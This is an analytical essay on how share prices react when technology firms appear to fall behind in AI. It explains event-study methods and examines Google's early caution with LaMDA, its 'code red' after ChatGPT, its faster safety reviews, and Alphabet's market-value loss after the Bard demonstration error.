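# Stock market reactions to firms seen as behind in AI

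## Reading the cost of falling behind from a share price

A company's share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn. When investors decide that a technology company is behind in artificial intelligence, its share price can fall several percent in a day, which for the largest firms means losing tens of billions of dollars in market value. The best-known example is Alphabet, Google's parent company, which lost roughly $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after its Bard chatbot made a mistake in a demonstration.

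Falls like this are relevant to AI safety because a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day) may have good reasons to delay, limit or withhold a model. Doing so openly, when it could have gone ahead sooner, is visible restraint, and shareholders might punish it. There are few direct observations of how they react, but many of price moves after other kinds of bad AI news. Whether those moves can be used to estimate the cost of restraint depends on what a price move measures and how precisely it can be measured for one company on one day.

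### Why a share price moves on news

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and buyers pay less for profits that will arrive late or might not arrive at all. News can therefore move the price by changing either the profits investors expect or the return they demand for waiting and bearing risk. Vuolteenaho (2002), in *What Drives Firm‐Level Stock Returns?*, separated the two effects statistically. For a typical share, news about future cash flows varied more than twice as much as news about the return investors require. Required returns also tended to move together across companies, while much of the cash-flow news was particular to each firm. So if one company's shares drop while the rest of the market is calm, the better first guess is that investors now expect it to earn less.

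Market value is the share price times the number of shares. When a company "loses $100 billion" in market value, investors have lowered their estimate of what it is worth, but no cash has left the company.

A share price responds only to the part of an announcement that investors did not expect. Suppose a company is worth $100 a share if its next model arrives on time and $95 if it is late, and investors put the chance of a delay at 80%. The shares will trade at about $96. If the company confirms the delay, they will fall to $95, a drop of about 1%, although the delay costs shareholders 5%. If it announces that the model is on time, they will rise by about 4%. The price change on the day a delay is announced therefore greatly understates the cost of the delay, and the error is largest for companies whose delays everyone expects.

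Investors also anticipate ordinary corporate news. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) examined 600 quarterly profit announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993, and sorted them by whether profits beat or missed analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%. Adjusted for market movements, shares of companies that missed fell by an average of 0.68% on the day of the announcement. Shares of companies that beat the forecast rose by 0.97%, and shares of companies close to the forecast barely moved. But the companies that missed had already lost 0.86% over the previous 20 trading days, as investors worked out much of the bad news before it was announced.

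### Separating the company from the market

Shares mostly rise and fall together, so a raw price change mixes the company's news with everyone else's. An event study is the standard way to separate them. It measures how a share price moved around a dated piece of news, after removing what the wider market explains. The usual version starts from the market model, which treats a share's daily return (its percentage change in price, plus any dividend) as a straight-line function of the market's return:

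R = α + β × Rm + ε

R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant α (alpha) is the return the share tends to have when the market does not move at all, usually close to zero for a single day. The slope β (beta) measures how strongly the share responds to the market: with a beta of 1.5, a 1% fall in the index goes with a 1.5% fall in the share. The last term, ε (epsilon), is whatever remains, and it averages zero. An analyst estimates α and β from a period before the news, typically 120 to 250 trading days, so that the news itself cannot distort them. The abnormal return is then the part of the day's return that the model does not explain:

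abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.5. It disappoints investors on a day when the market falls 2%, and its shares drop 7%. The market's fall alone would have lowered the shares by 1.5 × 2% = 3%, so the abnormal return is −7% − (−3%) = −4%. A newspaper would report a loss of $70 billion, but only $40 billion of that could be due to the company's own news.

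A share price can take more than a day to reflect news, and some news comes out after the exchange has closed. Analysts therefore choose an event window, the days around the news over which they measure its effect, and add up the abnormal returns inside it to get the cumulative abnormal return. If the invented company has an abnormal return of 1% the next day, its cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −3%.

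Estimating alpha and beta requires a price history, which a newly listed company, such as Anthropic in November 2026, does not have. For such cases MacKinlay describes a cruder version that sets alpha to zero and beta to one, which amounts to subtracting the market's return from the share's. He recommends it only where necessary, since a young technology company's shares may well move more sharply than the index.

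*Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that the error from using a wrong beta grows with the size of the market's move. It reworks a well-known case from November 2008, during the financial crisis, when news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. An earlier study found that financial firms with ties to him had gained around 2% or more. But the market rose 6.6% that day and 6.5% on the next trading day, and the connected firms had an average beta of 1.43, against 0.83 for the financial firms in the comparison group, so they would have risen faster anyway. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu instead compared them with a weighted mix of shares, drawn from all listed companies, that had tracked them closely before the news, the estimated gain fell to near zero. The same error can distort estimates of how shares react to AI news,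 some of which arrives while technology shares as a whole are moving sharply.

### How large a fall has to be

Even with a perfect beta, shares move for no reason anyone can identify. MacKinlay uses a standard deviation of 2% for a single company's daily abnormal return, and calls this close to the best case. By convention, a result is distinguishable from noise if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5% of the time, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For one company, that is a reaction of about 4%, which the invented company above only just exceeds. For a share with a daily standard deviation of 4%, the threshold is about 8%.

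Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect, and for a single company it is very low. With daily noise of 2%, MacKinlay calculates that a test would detect a true abnormal return of 2% only 17% of the time, and one of 1% only 8% of the time. By the same calculation, it would detect a true loss of 4% about half the time. With 20 companies that experience the same kind of event, the power for a 2% effect rises to 99%, because the unrelated movements largely cancel out. He concludes that tests on a single event are unlikely to be useful. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu likewise write of "insurmountable noise" when only one firm is involved, and treat such estimates as case studies.

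A 2% loss for a company worth $3 trillion is $60 billion, which any board would notice, but an event study would fail to detect it five times out of six. So if a developer holds back and its shares show no significant reaction, that is very weak evidence that holding back cost its shareholders nothing.

Event studies can also overstate a loss. Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, looked at how courts use the method in fraud cases, which usually concern one company and a few dates. They conclude that low power and confounding news (other news in the same window that could explain the move) produce a sizeable upward bias in the price effects that tests detect. With MacKinlay's numbers, a true loss of 2% and noise of 2%, only measured losses above about 4% pass the test, and these average about 5%, or two and a half times the true loss. Other bad news on the same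 day makes a large measured fall even more likely.

Newspapers select for large falls, much as the test does, because a 1% fall rarely makes a headline. The best-known AI losses drew attention because they were large, so some of them probably overstate the effect of the AI news on the firms' value.

The 4% rule also assumes that abnormal returns follow a bell curve, which daily share returns generally do not, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, tested the standard approach on a broad set of US shares from 2000 to 2007 and found that it both raised false alarms and missed real effects. They propose ranking the day's abnormal return against the share's own abnormal returns before the event and checking whether it falls among the most extreme few percent. This corrects the false alarms, at least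 in large samples, but small effects are still hard to detect in a volatile share.

### Four kinds of news in one headline

Suppose that a fall is large, clean and clearly about AI. It still matters what the investors learned. Headlines about companies "stumbling" in AI cover at least four different things:

- The firm cannot keep up. Its models are weaker than its rivals', or a product is late because the engineers cannot make it work. Investors revise their view of what the company is able to do, which may affect profits for years.
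- It made a public error, such as a wrong answer in a demonstration. This can be embarrassing while revealing little about the underlying technology.
- It spends too much. Capital spending (money for long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and AI chips) grows faster than investors think the revenue will justify. A company in this position is often racing as hard as it can.
- It chose to wait. It could have released or trained a model sooner, and publicly decided against it.

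Of the four cases, only the choice to wait is visible restraint. Most of the dramatic numbers come from the other three and can't simply be applied to it. A share price fall over AI spending might even be evidence in favor of restraint, since those investors want the company to spend less. The 101 firms in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* lost 5.25% on average, but they had missed a promised launch date, which is different from choosing to wait.

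In principle, a firm that chooses to delay a product should lose fairly little. If the product will earn steady profits for ten years, launching it two months late costs under 2% of them, provided customers are still there when it launches. The cost rises if rivals use the two months to take customers who never come back. The delay could also be a net gain if it prevents an accident or a lawsuit that investors were worried about.

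Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has chosen to delay a model or failed to build a good one. A company with a disappointing model has every reason to describe its delay as caution, and investors know this. They may therefore react to a sincere pause as if the company had fallen behind its rivals, even if it has not. If so, the share price falls that followed real failures are some evidence of how investors would react to a deliberate pause, but only to the extent that they disbelieve the company's explanation. A developer that has just released the best model available is presumably easier to believe than one that is widely thought to be struggling.

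### Four checks

Share prices are noisy, so no single test is conclusive, but four checks rule out the worst interpretations: the exact timing of the drop, other news that could explain it, how rivals' shares moved, and whether the loss lasted.

Timing comes first because it is easy to check and can rule out an explanation altogether. If the shares fell in the morning and the company made its announcement in the afternoon, the announcement did not cause the fall unless somebody leaked it. When the date is uncertain, MacKinlay recommends a two-day window, the day of the news and the day after. A longer window adds more noise. When the hour is known, the window can be shorter. In the Geithner case, researchers measured the first day's return from 3 p.m., when the news leaked, to the close at 4 p.m. It also matters when investors first had reason to suspect the news, which may be weeks before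 the company confirmed it.

Confounding news is harder to deal with. Companies often discuss AI in their quarterly results, alongside revenue, profit margins and spending plans, and the share price reacts to all of it at once. According to *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation*, an article in the Texas Law Review, an event study has limited capacity to divide such a move among the pieces of news, some of which may have offset each other. Sometimes an analyst can only list the other news and avoid attributing the whole loss to AI.

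Rivals' share prices can help show why a company's shares fell. If investors think the company has lost ground to a competitor, the competitor's shares should hold steady or rise. A fall across all AI companies more likely reflects a change in sentiment about the industry, or about risk in general. Rivals are less useful for estimating how the company's shares would have moved without the news, because comparing it with a competitor that gained from its setback overstates its loss.

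A share price fall that reverses within days may have been an overreaction. According to *The Logic and Limits*, an event study can show that a price change was highly unusual, but not whether it was rational. In a 2014 Supreme Court case over alleged fraud at Halliburton, an oil services company, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether the method could distinguish the effect of the facts from an irrational reaction to them. Counsel answered that it was very effective at this, which the paper says was wrong. Later price movements give a hint. *Stock returns after major price shocks* (Savor, 2012) studied large price moves and used analysts' reports as a sign of whether real information lay behind them. Moves accompanied by information tended to continue in the same direction, while those without it tended to reverse.

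These are averages over many shares, however, and for one company, whether a loss lasted is the hardest of the four questions to answer. Noise grows with the square root of the number of days. A share with 2% daily noise has about 9% noise over 20 trading days, so a cumulative abnormal return would need to exceed roughly 18% to stand out. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu add that any error in the model also builds up over time, and they trust the traditional method only for short windows and events whose timing is unrelated to market conditions. If a share is back at its old price three months later, the original fall may have been a mistake, or it may equally have been correct and later offset by unrelated good news.

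## Google's caution over chatbots and its "code red" after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot at least 18 months before OpenAI, then a small San Francisco company, released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google let outsiders use only small parts of its chatbot. This is a rare example of visible restraint at a large listed company. It also shows how quickly restraint can end, because Google changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

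### What Google held back

Google announced the chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in May 2021. It is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. In the announcement, *LaMDA*, Google said the model could converse freely on a seemingly endless range of topics. Google also cautioned that language models often get facts wrong and can pick up bias and hateful speech from their training text, and that people can misuse even a carefully trained model.

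*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper, shows that these problems were real. Making the model larger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. Google therefore trained it further on replies that paid raters had labeled, and used the model's own predictions of those ratings to filter out unsafe answers. To improve accuracy, Google connected it to a search tool, which the model queries after drafting a reply so that it can revise the draft using the results. In one conversation, the draft said the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although he had been working for about fifty years before her first solo exhibition. After two searches, the model dropped the claim and mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement instead.

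Even when the model had the search tool, raters could trace only 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims to a known source. The model remained well behind the human raters, who had the same tools, on both safety and sourcing. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe for eventually making production-ready versions.

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who helped build Google's chatbot and co-wrote the paper on it, had pushed for a public release since early 2021 or before, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that appeared in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. They asked Google to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and to add it to its voice helper, Google Assistant. Executives replied that the technology fell short of company standards for safety and fairness, according to Digital Trends' summary of the same investigation.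 Both men eventually quit the company.

Google gave the public limited access to LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app it opened to small groups of US users in August 2022, as SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported. The app offered three narrow demonstrations. One described imaginary places, another broke a goal into subtasks, and the third talked only about dogs. When the app reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) said that specialists who deliberately attacked the model had found further harmful outputs, some subtle, and that its filters had reduced but not eliminated the risk.

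Google's executives defended this policy in public. In November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that Google would not yet let people produce material en masse without controls. "I don't think it would be responsible," he said, in remarks that Fortune (2023) published.

### Safety and advertising

Google also had a commercial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, and Grant and Metz pointed out in The New York Times that chatbots are badly suited to delivering ads. A search page earns money when someone clicks on a sponsored link, and a person who already has a complete answer has little reason to click. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* adds that an ad inside a conversational reply feels like a sales pitch. On this view, Google had little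 reason to move people away from the results page until it knew how to earn money from conversation.

Evidence from the US government's antitrust case against Google shows that the company later considered ad revenue when planning AI features for Search. Google's *Exec Review*, a set of slides about adding Gemini to Search, lists "Preserve ads revenue" as a principle, alongside regulatory compliance and making a product that users find valuable. The slides date from after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show what executives were thinking in 2021.

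A false answer can hurt the person who relies on it and damage the brand of a company that people use to look things up, so an executive who worries about accuracy may be thinking of either. Google's decisions offer some evidence of its motives. Protecting its advertising business explains well why Google did not put a chatbot at the front of its search engine, but explains much less well why it turned down a public demonstration or limited an experimental app to conversations about dogs. Safety concerns probably contributed, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

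ChatGPT did not weaken Google's safety reason for waiting, since LaMDA was no less prone to error in December 2022 than it had been in November. But it reversed the commercial reason. Waiting had protected Google's advertising business while the public had no popular alternative to a search engine, and now that ChatGPT offered one, waiting put that business at risk.

### The "code red"

Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a panel of Google executives met to review the company's AI plans. The panel included Jeff Dean, the head of AI, and Kent Walker, the chief legal officer.

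Executives were still defending caution, both publicly and to staff. At a company-wide meeting in December, employees asked whether Google was losing its lead despite having similar technology. CNBC obtained details of the meeting, which other outlets then repeated. According to 9to5Google (2022), Dean acknowledged that ChatGPT met a need people seem to have, then immediately discussed its problems. Gizmodo reported that he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, argued that Google had more to lose from mistakes than a small startup did. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes James Manyika, a senior vice president, making a similar case at a conference that month, where he warned of "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges".

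On December 21, The New York Times published Grant and Metz's report that Google's management had declared a "code red". Drawing on a memo and an audio recording, they wrote that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had moved staff from research, Trust and Safety (which handles harmful content) and other departments to work on new AI products, which it aimed to have ready for a conference in May. Pichai later denied having declared the code red himself, according to Platformer's *How Google is making up for lost time*.

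Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019, but in December 2022 they met several times with executives at Pichai's invitation, approved plans and pitched ideas for chatbot features in search. The Times reported this on January 20, 2023, in an article that Khaleej Times reprinted. Brin stayed involved, and the introduction to his *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), a talk at Stanford, describes him as involved in the company's work on Gemini.

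The same article drew on an internal slide presentation that listed more than 20 products for 2023. They included a search engine with chatbot features, an image generator, a tool that summarized videos, a green-screen feature for YouTube, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, and several programs to help outside developers write code or build AI prototypes. Many had little to do with answering questions, which suggests that Google was trying to correct a general impression that it was behind in AI, as well as to match ChatGPT.

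### Faster reviews and a lower bar

The slides also described a fast track for safety review, the "Green Lane" initiative, which pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them more quickly. Teams developing AI would find ways to conduct some of their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase".

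The presentation set accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation as priorities for Google's planned chatbot in search. It set a lower standard for other products, where Google aimed to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. Google was speeding up its reviews even though its own analysis found that its tools were worse than OpenAI's, by OpenAI's self-reported figures, at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content.

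*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Before releasing a product, Google scored its readiness in several categories. At a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that checked products against Google's AI principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Leaders also thought the public might forgive a product's flaws if Google called it an experiment.

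Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, went through this process in early 2023. Employees who tested it shortly before its release reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and that some of its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, one employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it. At a staff meeting covered by Fortune (2023), another employee called the rush a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy. Pichai rejected the premise and said Google had worked on AI for a long time.

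In March, Gennai's reviewers concluded that Bard might do harm and should not be released yet. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled them, and Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterward. Gennai disputed that account. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

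Workers who talk to a reporter about ethical lapses are unlikely to be typical of staff. Some people at Google told Bloomberg that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and a spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority. But even by Gennai's account, reviewers advised against a launch and executives launched anyway. Gennai's own remarks are also the source for the claim about the lower fairness threshold.

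### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Until April 2023 Alphabet had two leading AI laboratories. Google Brain was part of Google's research division, while DeepMind, a London company that Google acquired in 2014, operated more independently. On April 20 Pichai announced that they would merge into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and the combined teams would start building a series of large models, which became Gemini.

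Pichai presented the merger as a way to build more capable systems more safely. More obviously, it allowed faster work, because two teams that had built separate models and made separate demands on Alphabet's computers could now work on one model. Three months earlier, Hassabis had urged AI developers to be more cautious in an interview with Time magazine. His appointment put him in charge of catching up with OpenAI, though it might also have strengthened the case for caution inside Google.

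### Alphabet's shares over these weeks

Alphabet's closing prices give little sign that shareholders forced any of this. The shares rose about 6% on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the S&P 500 rose 3% after the Federal Reserve chair hinted that interest rates would rise more slowly. Few investors had heard of the chatbot at that point. Both the shares and the index were almost flat the next day.

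Alphabet's shares fell about 1.5% over December 21 and 22, around the time of the "code red" report, while the index ended roughly where it had started. With daily noise of 2%, a two-day abnormal return would need to exceed about 5.5% to be distinguishable from that noise. The shares did not trail the index by much more than two percentage points on any day that December.

Alphabet's largest move in January was a rise of more than 5% on January 20, when the Times reported the founders' return and the long product list. The index rose about 2% that day. But Alphabet also announced 12,000 job cuts the same day, and investors often welcome lower costs, so the gain can't be credited to the AI plans.

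Alphabet's shares lost about 12.5% in December, against 6% for the S&P 500 and almost 9% for the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies. ChatGPT might explain the whole 6.5-point gap with the S&P 500, in which case it cost Alphabet's shareholders around $85 billion. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, was already describing a persistent fear that language models would displace Google as people's way into the internet, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. But a single share's ordinary fluctuations can easily produce a gap of that size over a month. By early February, before the fall that followed the Bard demonstration, the shares had climbed back above their November 30 close.

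Google gave up much of its caution before that caution had clearly hurt its share price. Fear of a rival seems to have been enough, though executives may have expected the shares to fall if they did nothing. A threat to the source of 80% of revenue would worry any board, whatever the share price did. A developer with less to lose from a rival's product might have stayed cautious for longer.

Private companies can also feel this kind of alarm. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares. Goldman (2025) attributed the declaration to competition from Google in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*.

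## Alphabet's fall after the Bard demonstration, February 2023

Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% on February 8, 2023, two days after Google announced Bard, the chatbot it had been rushing to prepare since its "code red" in December. The $100 billion loss in market value is usually attributed to Bard's wrong answer about a telescope, but investors also got other news about Google's position in AI that week. They may have sold because Google was behind, because it had been careless, or because Microsoft was attacking its search business. These explanations have very different implications for how much investors penalize a company for holding back on AI.

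### From Monday to Thursday

Google had raised expectations the week before. When Alphabet (2023) published its quarterly results on Thursday, February 2, Pichai said he was excited by the "AI-driven leaps we're about to unveil in Search and beyond". Profit was $1.05 a share, below the $1.18 analysts had expected, according to Media Confidential's *Alphabet Misses Revenue Expectations* (2023). The shares had risen 7.28% on Thursday before the results came out, and they fell 2.75% on Friday.

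On Monday, February 6, Pichai announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had kept mostly internal since 2021. "Trusted testers" would try it first, and the public would get access in the coming weeks.

Google also posted a short animated advertisement on Twitter. In it, someone asks Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. In fact, the Very Large Telescope, a European observatory in Chile, took the first such picture in 2004, and astronomers confirmed in 2005 that it showed a planet, as Bove (2023) explained in *A robot's $100 billion error*. The Webb telescope launched in 2021.

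TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* (2023) defends Bard's answer by suggesting that it might have referred to the first pictures of one particular planet, LHS 475 b, which the Webb telescope had recently observed. This defense is unconvincing because astronomers detected the planet from the dimming of its star and did not photograph it. A parent reading the answer aloud would in any case have told the child something false.

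On Tuesday Microsoft presented new versions of its Bing search engine and Edge browser. Both used technology from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. Bing was a distant second to Google in search, but it would now answer questions in conversation. The same day, an astronomer corrected the Bard advertisement in a Twitter post that Windows Central's *Google fumbles Bard AI with a glaring error* reproduced.

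On Wednesday, Reuters reported the error and Google streamed an event from Paris. Executives showed Bard listing the pros and cons of electric cars and planning a trip in Northern California. They also presented AI improvements to Maps and to Lens, Google's tool for searching with a phone camera. Coulter and Bensinger (2023) noted in the main Reuters report, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, that the executives did not explain how or when Bard would become part of Google's main search engine.

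Alphabet lists two classes of shares, class A with votes and class C without, which trade at nearly the same price. The class A shares fell as low as $98.04 on Wednesday, down 8.9%, according to Business Insider's *Alphabet slides 9% after a report the tech titan's ad* (2023). They closed at $99.37, down 7.68%. Trading volume was nearly three times the average for the previous 50 days.

The table gives class A closing prices from Statfolio's *Apple Inc. stock outperforms market on strong trading day*, MarketWatch (2023) and Coinspeaker's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Slide 7% as Analysts Disapprove of Google AI Event*. Monday's figures were calculated from Tuesday's prices and percentage gains.

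| Day | Event | Alphabet close | Alphabet change | Nasdaq Composite change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, Feb. 3 | First trading day after Alphabet's weak results | $104.78 | −2.75% | −1.59% |
| Monday, Feb. 6 | Google announces Bard | about $102.90 | −1.8% | −1.0% |
| Tuesday, Feb. 7 | Microsoft presents the new Bing | $107.64 | +4.61% | +1.90% |
| Wednesday, Feb. 8 | Reuters reports the error; Paris event | $99.37 | −7.68% | −1.68% |

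Alphabet's shares lost just over 4% more on Thursday, bringing the two-day loss to about $160 billion, according to KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?*.

### How much of the fall was Alphabet's own

Alphabet had about 12.81 billion shares, according to an April 2023 report from a student investment fund at the University of Iowa. Wednesday's drop of $8.27 a share therefore comes to about $106 billion in market value, which matches the figure in the headlines.

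Some of that belongs to the wider market. The S&P 500 fell 1.11% that day, as Valetkevitch (2023) reported in *US STOCKS-Wall St falls after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares sink*. Officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had said that more interest rate rises were coming, and investors were giving back some of Tuesday's gains. The Iowa fund put Alphabet's beta at 1.15. With an alpha of zero, the abnormal return is:

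expected return = 1.15 × (−1.11%) = −1.28%

abnormal return = −7.68% − (−1.28%) = −6.40%

Alphabet was worth about $1.38 trillion on Tuesday evening, so the abnormal loss was about $88 billion, and the market's fall accounts for the other $18 billion. The fund's beta dates from two months after the event, but its exact value makes little difference because the market moved only about 1% that day. A beta of 1.0 gives an abnormal return of −6.6%, and 1.5 gives −6.0%. Alphabet was also the biggest drag on the S&P 500 that day, so its own fall caused a little of the index's, and the true abnormal loss was slightly larger than calculated.

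With the 2% standard deviation that MacKinlay uses for a single share, a 6.4% loss is 3.2 standard deviations, far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 4%. But Alphabet's shares were more volatile than that in early 2023. They had moved by more than 4% on two of the four previous trading days, including one rise almost as large as Wednesday's fall. If the standard deviation was 3%, the loss only just exceeds the threshold, which rises to 5.9%, and if it was 4%, the loss is not significant.

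Ranking the fall against the share's own history, as Gelbach and colleagues recommend, gives a similar answer. During Wednesday's trading the shares were heading for their biggest drop since October 26, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet falls most in three months on Bard accuracy concerns* (2023), which would make it the worst day in about 70 trading days. The fall was unusual and probably not just noise, but the shares had fallen similarly less than four months earlier.

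The result also depends on where the event window starts. Alphabet's shares had beaten the Nasdaq by 2.7 percentage points on Tuesday, and some of Wednesday's fall undid that gain. From Monday's close to Wednesday's, the shares fell 3.4% while the Nasdaq rose 0.2%, a gap of 3.6 points that is within the range of ordinary two-day noise. An analyst who thinks the Bing launch was the important news would have to start the window on Tuesday, and would find no clear loss until the shares fell again on Thursday.

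### Behind, careless or under attack

Reuters reporters found the error "just before" the Paris event according to Coulter and Bensinger, but hours before it according to the South China Morning Post's *Google's ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*. The event was due to start on Wednesday at 2:30 p.m. in Paris (8:30 a.m. in New York), an hour before regular trading opens. Investors therefore had news of the error and the event at nearly the same time, and no choice of event window can separate their reactions to the two.

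Reporters explained the fall differently. CNBC reported that the shares slid during the Paris event and inferred that investors had hoped for more. Its article, which Newsio reprinted as *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023), does not mention the telescope error. Coulter and Bensinger cited both the error and an event that "failed to dazzle". Neither account offers evidence beyond timing and interviews.

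One explanation is that investors concluded Google could not match Microsoft and OpenAI. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had led in AI for years but seemed to have "fallen asleep" on using the technology in search. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence called Monday's presentation of Bard underwhelming. Google had only promised to release Bard in the coming weeks, when Microsoft already had a product to show.

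Investors had known most of this since Monday, when they learned that Bard was not open to the public and Alphabet's shares trailed the Nasdaq by less than one percentage point. On Tuesday they saw Microsoft's product and still bought Alphabet shares. Alphabet's lag in AI can therefore explain Wednesday's fall only if the Paris event surprised investors. That is possible, because Pichai had promised leaps in search, and some of Tuesday's buyers may have expected an answer to Bing the next morning but got no launch date.

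Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, said the same day that Google would catch up, and predicted that it would present an impressive product at its conference in May (Invezz, 2023).

Google had rushed out an advertisement that nobody had checked properly, and investors may have worried about what else it would rush. Windows Central pointed out that a traditional Google search returned the correct answer. In its statement, Google stressed "the importance of a rigorous testing process". Employees were harsher, calling the launch rushed and botched on an internal forum, according to Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023).

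The timing is consistent with the error having caused the fall, since the shares dropped when Reuters publicized it. An astronomer had posted the correction on Twitter on Tuesday with no visible effect on the price, though few investors probably saw it. But the error revealed very little about the technology. Google had warned in 2021 that language models get facts wrong, and ChatGPT was widely admired even though it also made mistakes.

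The size of the loss is hard to explain by Google's carelessness alone. Suppose that in the worst case Google would eventually lose half its profits. To justify a 6.4% fall, investors would have had to raise the probability of that case by about 13 percentage points in a day. One bad sentence in an advertisement for an unreleased product doesn't seem like enough evidence for that. Either the sentence confirmed something investors already feared, or they overreacted.

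Microsoft threatened Google's profits from search. Even if Google built an excellent chatbot, it might earn less, because it would have to compete for users it had been getting almost automatically and because conversations leave less room for ads. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT and the new Bing had created a narrative that Google's search business model was under threat. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which owned shares in both companies, said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft would be a formidable competitor in Google's core business.

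Lip added that Bing was still far behind, and several analysts agreed. Brent Thill of Jefferies wrote that Microsoft would need a crowbar to pry advertisers away from Google. UBS saw a "mountain to climb". Morgan Stanley warned that changing search habits is difficult and expensive, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023).

The prices give this explanation only weak support. Microsoft's shares rose 4.2% on Tuesday, when it presented Bing, but Alphabet's rose slightly more. If investors had thought Bing would take Google's profits, they should have sold Alphabet that day. On Wednesday Microsoft's shares climbed by around 3% and then lost most of the gain. They were up 0.5% in late afternoon trading, when the S&P 500 was down about 1%, according to *US STOCKS-Wall St eases after recent strong gains, Alphabet shares fall* (Valetkevitch,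 2023). For Microsoft, a lead of 1.5 points over the index is worth about $30 billion, roughly a third of Alphabet's abnormal loss. The explanation could still be right, since a price war can reduce both companies' profits.

Bloomberg compared Wednesday's fall with the 2.8% drop after Alphabet's disappointing results the previous week, and took the difference as a sign of how much success in AI now mattered to investors. The comparison is unfair because investors may well have expected a poor quarter for advertising.

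The fall was most plausibly a reaction to both Google's perceived lag in AI and its carelessness. Investors already suspected that Google was behind, and the mistake made that suspicion more vivid on a morning when Google offered nothing to ease it. One Google employee wrote on the internal forum, "Rushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us". Luria likewise said that Google's scramble to catch up had led to a rushed announcement and then to the wrong answer. Thursday's fall fits this explanation slightly better than carelessness alone, because investors already knew about the error by then, but a 4% move is close to the edge of normal variation.

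### The same loss as an argument for waiting

If investors sold because Google was behind, it would presumably have lost more by waiting longer. The $88 billion would then be a rough guide to how much a company can lose when investors think it is behind, and a developer considering a delay would have reason to worry about looking slow.

If investors sold because Google was careless, the $88 billion loss was a cost of racing rather than of restraint. In that case, Google would have avoided the loss by keeping Bard back for another month, testing it and checking its advertisement. Three business professors quoted by Indiana University's Kelley School of Business drew this kind of lesson. They suggested that when a chatbot has low confidence in an answer, showing ordinary search results may be better than hastily releasing another AI that confidently gets things wrong.

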